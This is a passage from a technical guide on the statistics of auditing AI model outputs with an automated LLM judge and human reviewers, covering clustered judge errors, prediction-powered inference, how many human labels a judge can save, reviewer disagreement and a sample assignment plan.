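Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. Suppose the judge overstates the failure rate by 1 point for English prompts and by 5 points for Polish ones. If the auditor applies the same correction to both languages, it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other, and Polish looks 4 points worse relative to English than it is. Mozer shows that more human reviews don't reduce this bias.

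### When the judge's errors cluster

In a two-stage sample, the relevant ρ is that of the human-minus-judge differences. This ρ can be high even if failures are scattered, for example if the judge misreads one template's format and flags most of that template's outputs.

With ten reviews in each of 40 families, human reviews alone give a standard error of 1.64 points. The table shows the effect of adding the more accurate judge, with λ = 1.

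| ρ of the judge's errors | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 |

If the judge's errors have a ρ above about 0.55, using this judge makes the estimate worse than human reviews alone. If the failures had a ρ of 0, human reviews alone would give a standard error of 0.98 points, and a ρ of 0.2 in the judge's errors would be enough for the judge to make the estimate worse. But with one review in each of the 400 families, even a ρ of 0.5 in the judge's errors gives a standard error of 0.47 points, because the sample includes every family.

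Two studies suggest that judges' errors concentrate in certain kinds of item. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three people labeled 1,000 responses to prompts with five framings. GPT-5.5 agreed with the reviewers' majority label on 90.8% of valid responses. Agreement was lowest for covert prompts, where the reviewers also agreed least with each other. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right on 96.6% of all items but only 61.8% of ambiguous ones, which accounted for 359 of their 406 errors.

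The survey formula covers clustered samples. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate for any design with known joint selection probabilities, using prediction errors in place of outcomes. The auditor can likewise compute the clustered standard error from the human-minus-judge differences.

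*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the newer method to families in which people have reviewed all, some or none of the outputs. Broska and Howes tested it on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, estimating the share of frames that showed the prime minister. People had labelled every frame, and a face recognition program supplied the predictions. Within broadcasts, ρ was 0.71 for the prime minister's appearances and 0.50 for the program's errors. Intervals that ignored the grouping by broadcast contained the true share 25% to 54% of the time, while the new method's intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in nearly all cases.

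Labels were most useful when spread across all broadcasts. With 5% of frames labelled, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error. Predictions improved the spread-out design by at most 17%, because most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample. Predictions may help more in an audit of a fixed archive, which doesn't have that source of error if the judge scores every family. The method allows only one level of clustering, and it doesn't allow auditors to use the judge's scores to choose what to label.

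### How many human reviews a judge can save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many reviews are needed for a given precision. Let n\* be the number of reviews needed without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and R² the squared correlation between human and judge ratings. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

human reviews needed = n\* × (1 − R²) × N / (N − n\*R²)

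If n\* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the judge score more outputs cannot reduce the number of human reviews below n\*(1 − R²), or 60.

In the running example, the more accurate judge has an R² of about 0.60, so 164 human reviews could replace 400. The judge with more false alarms has an R² of 0.29 and would require 284. These figures assume that outputs are independent, that human ratings are correct and that the auditor knows R². If a pilot overestimates R², the audit will include too few human reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a conservatively low R².

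The auditor needs even fewer human reviews if different groups are reviewed at different rates. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human reviews without a judge, the best plan takes 33 reviews in the group where the judge is more reliable and 61 in the other, or 94 in total. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take 101.

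The largest saving Kim found over uniform review was 12.9%, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it was just over 2%. Savings are larger when the judge predicts well for most of the archive, because uniform review then wastes the most effort. Kim calls this a two-stage design, but the stages are judge scores and human reviews, not families and outputs.

Gains can be much smaller than one would expect from a high R². *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared people's survey answers with language models' predictions. In one survey, agreement was fairly high on average, but the best weight for the predictions was zero on 26 of 68 questions. Using the best weights reduced the squared error by 3.6% in that survey and 1.5% in another. Moving human responses to the questions that the models predicted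 badly raised the total reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Choi and colleagues tested a different way to use a judge. Eight models judged each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a target model on each of two tests. People's labels serve only to measure two properties of the judge:

- its sensitivity s, the share of correct answers it accepts
- its false-positive rate f, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

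If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, then q = s × accuracy + f × (1 − accuracy), so

accuracy = (q − f)/(s − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, s − f is 0.35, and dividing by it makes any error in q almost three times as large.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs needed fewer human labels than direct random review. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would take about four times as many human labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct review needed 1.45 times as many human labels as using the judge.

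These comparisons favour the judge in some ways. They assume unlimited automated judgments and an ideal mix of correct and wrong answers for measuring s and f, and they leave out the work of finding those answers. When Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judge, using it saved money in the six successful pairs only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

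The other 50 judges could still be useful in prediction-powered inference, which also uses the human labels as direct evidence of the failure rate. In the running example, with the judge that flags 5% of good outputs, the method of Choi and colleagues would need more than twice as many labels as direct review. With the same judge and the best λ, prediction-powered inference would need 29% fewer labels than direct review.

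False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues consider a true violation rate of 0.1% and a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of good items. If the judge also catches 90% of violations, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. Pinterest therefore measures the judge's error rates on a random subsample from the same design, and corrects the published rate if false alarms become common enough to matter.

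### Asking the judge again

Running the judge several times on the same output adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings per item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones when seven open models judged whether answers in the VerifyBench test matched a reference answer.

The effective number of ratings can't exceed 1/ρ. For the least correlated judge, that limit is 1.99, and going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89. Using different judges may not solve the problem either, because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that panels of different models also make correlated errors.

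A few human labels were more useful. In 35 settings where judges accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, having people label 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The labelled items were chosen to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set, so a random sample would do somewhat worse.

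### Reviewers also differ

Corrections based on human reviews contain the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose one reviewer would mark 1% of a set of outputs as failures and another would mark 7% of the same outputs. If they each review a different family, the two families will appear to differ by 6 points even if their true failure rates are equal. This also raises the estimate of ρ between families.

Reading more outputs doesn't average out the differences between reviewers. If these four are a random sample of qualified reviewers and each judges 100 random outputs, their differences contribute a standard error of 1.29 points. Combined with 0.98 points from the choice of outputs, the total standard error is 1.62 points. Using eight reviewers with 50 outputs each would reduce the reviewers' contribution to 0.91 points.

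High agreement between reviewers is no more reassuring than high agreement with an automated judge. Two reviewers who each marked a random 4% of outputs as failures would agree on about 92% of outputs.

For the second review, *Tiny Moves* (2026) kept both raters from seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. It counted an error only if both flagged it, which is a strict rule for rare failures. If each rater independently recognises 80% of failures, both will recognise only 64%. Having a third person settle disagreements, as in VerifyBench, avoids this loss.

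### An assignment plan

With a budget of 400 judgments and four reviewers, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before the audit, all four reviewers judge the same 50 practice outputs, including many borderline ones, and discuss their disagreements. These outputs don't count towards the failure rate.
2. The auditor draws 170 families at random and two outputs from each. The two outputs go to different reviewers, rotating through the six possible pairs, so each reviewer gets 85 outputs.
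3. Reviewers see the outputs in random order, without the family label or the judge's verdict. If the audit compares two models, the same reviewer judges both models' responses to a prompt without knowing which is which.
4. Another reviewer checks every output that the first reviewer or the automated judge flagged, plus a random selection of the rest. With the more accurate judge, this means about 17 flagged outputs and 43 others. The second reviewer doesn't know the earlier verdict.
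5. A third reviewer settles disagreements.

The 43 unflagged outputs represent about 323, so each missed failure among them counts as 7.5 failures in the estimate. Checking only the flagged outputs would remove false alarms but never find missed failures, which would push the estimated failure rate down.

With the second reviews, the reviewers can cover only 340 different outputs instead of 400. The standard error from human reviews alone therefore rises from 0.97 to 1.06 points. These figures don't include differences between reviewers or the uncertainty from checking only some unflagged outputs. The auditor can recalculate the failure rate four times, leaving out one reviewer each time, to see whether the result depends heavily on one person's judgment.
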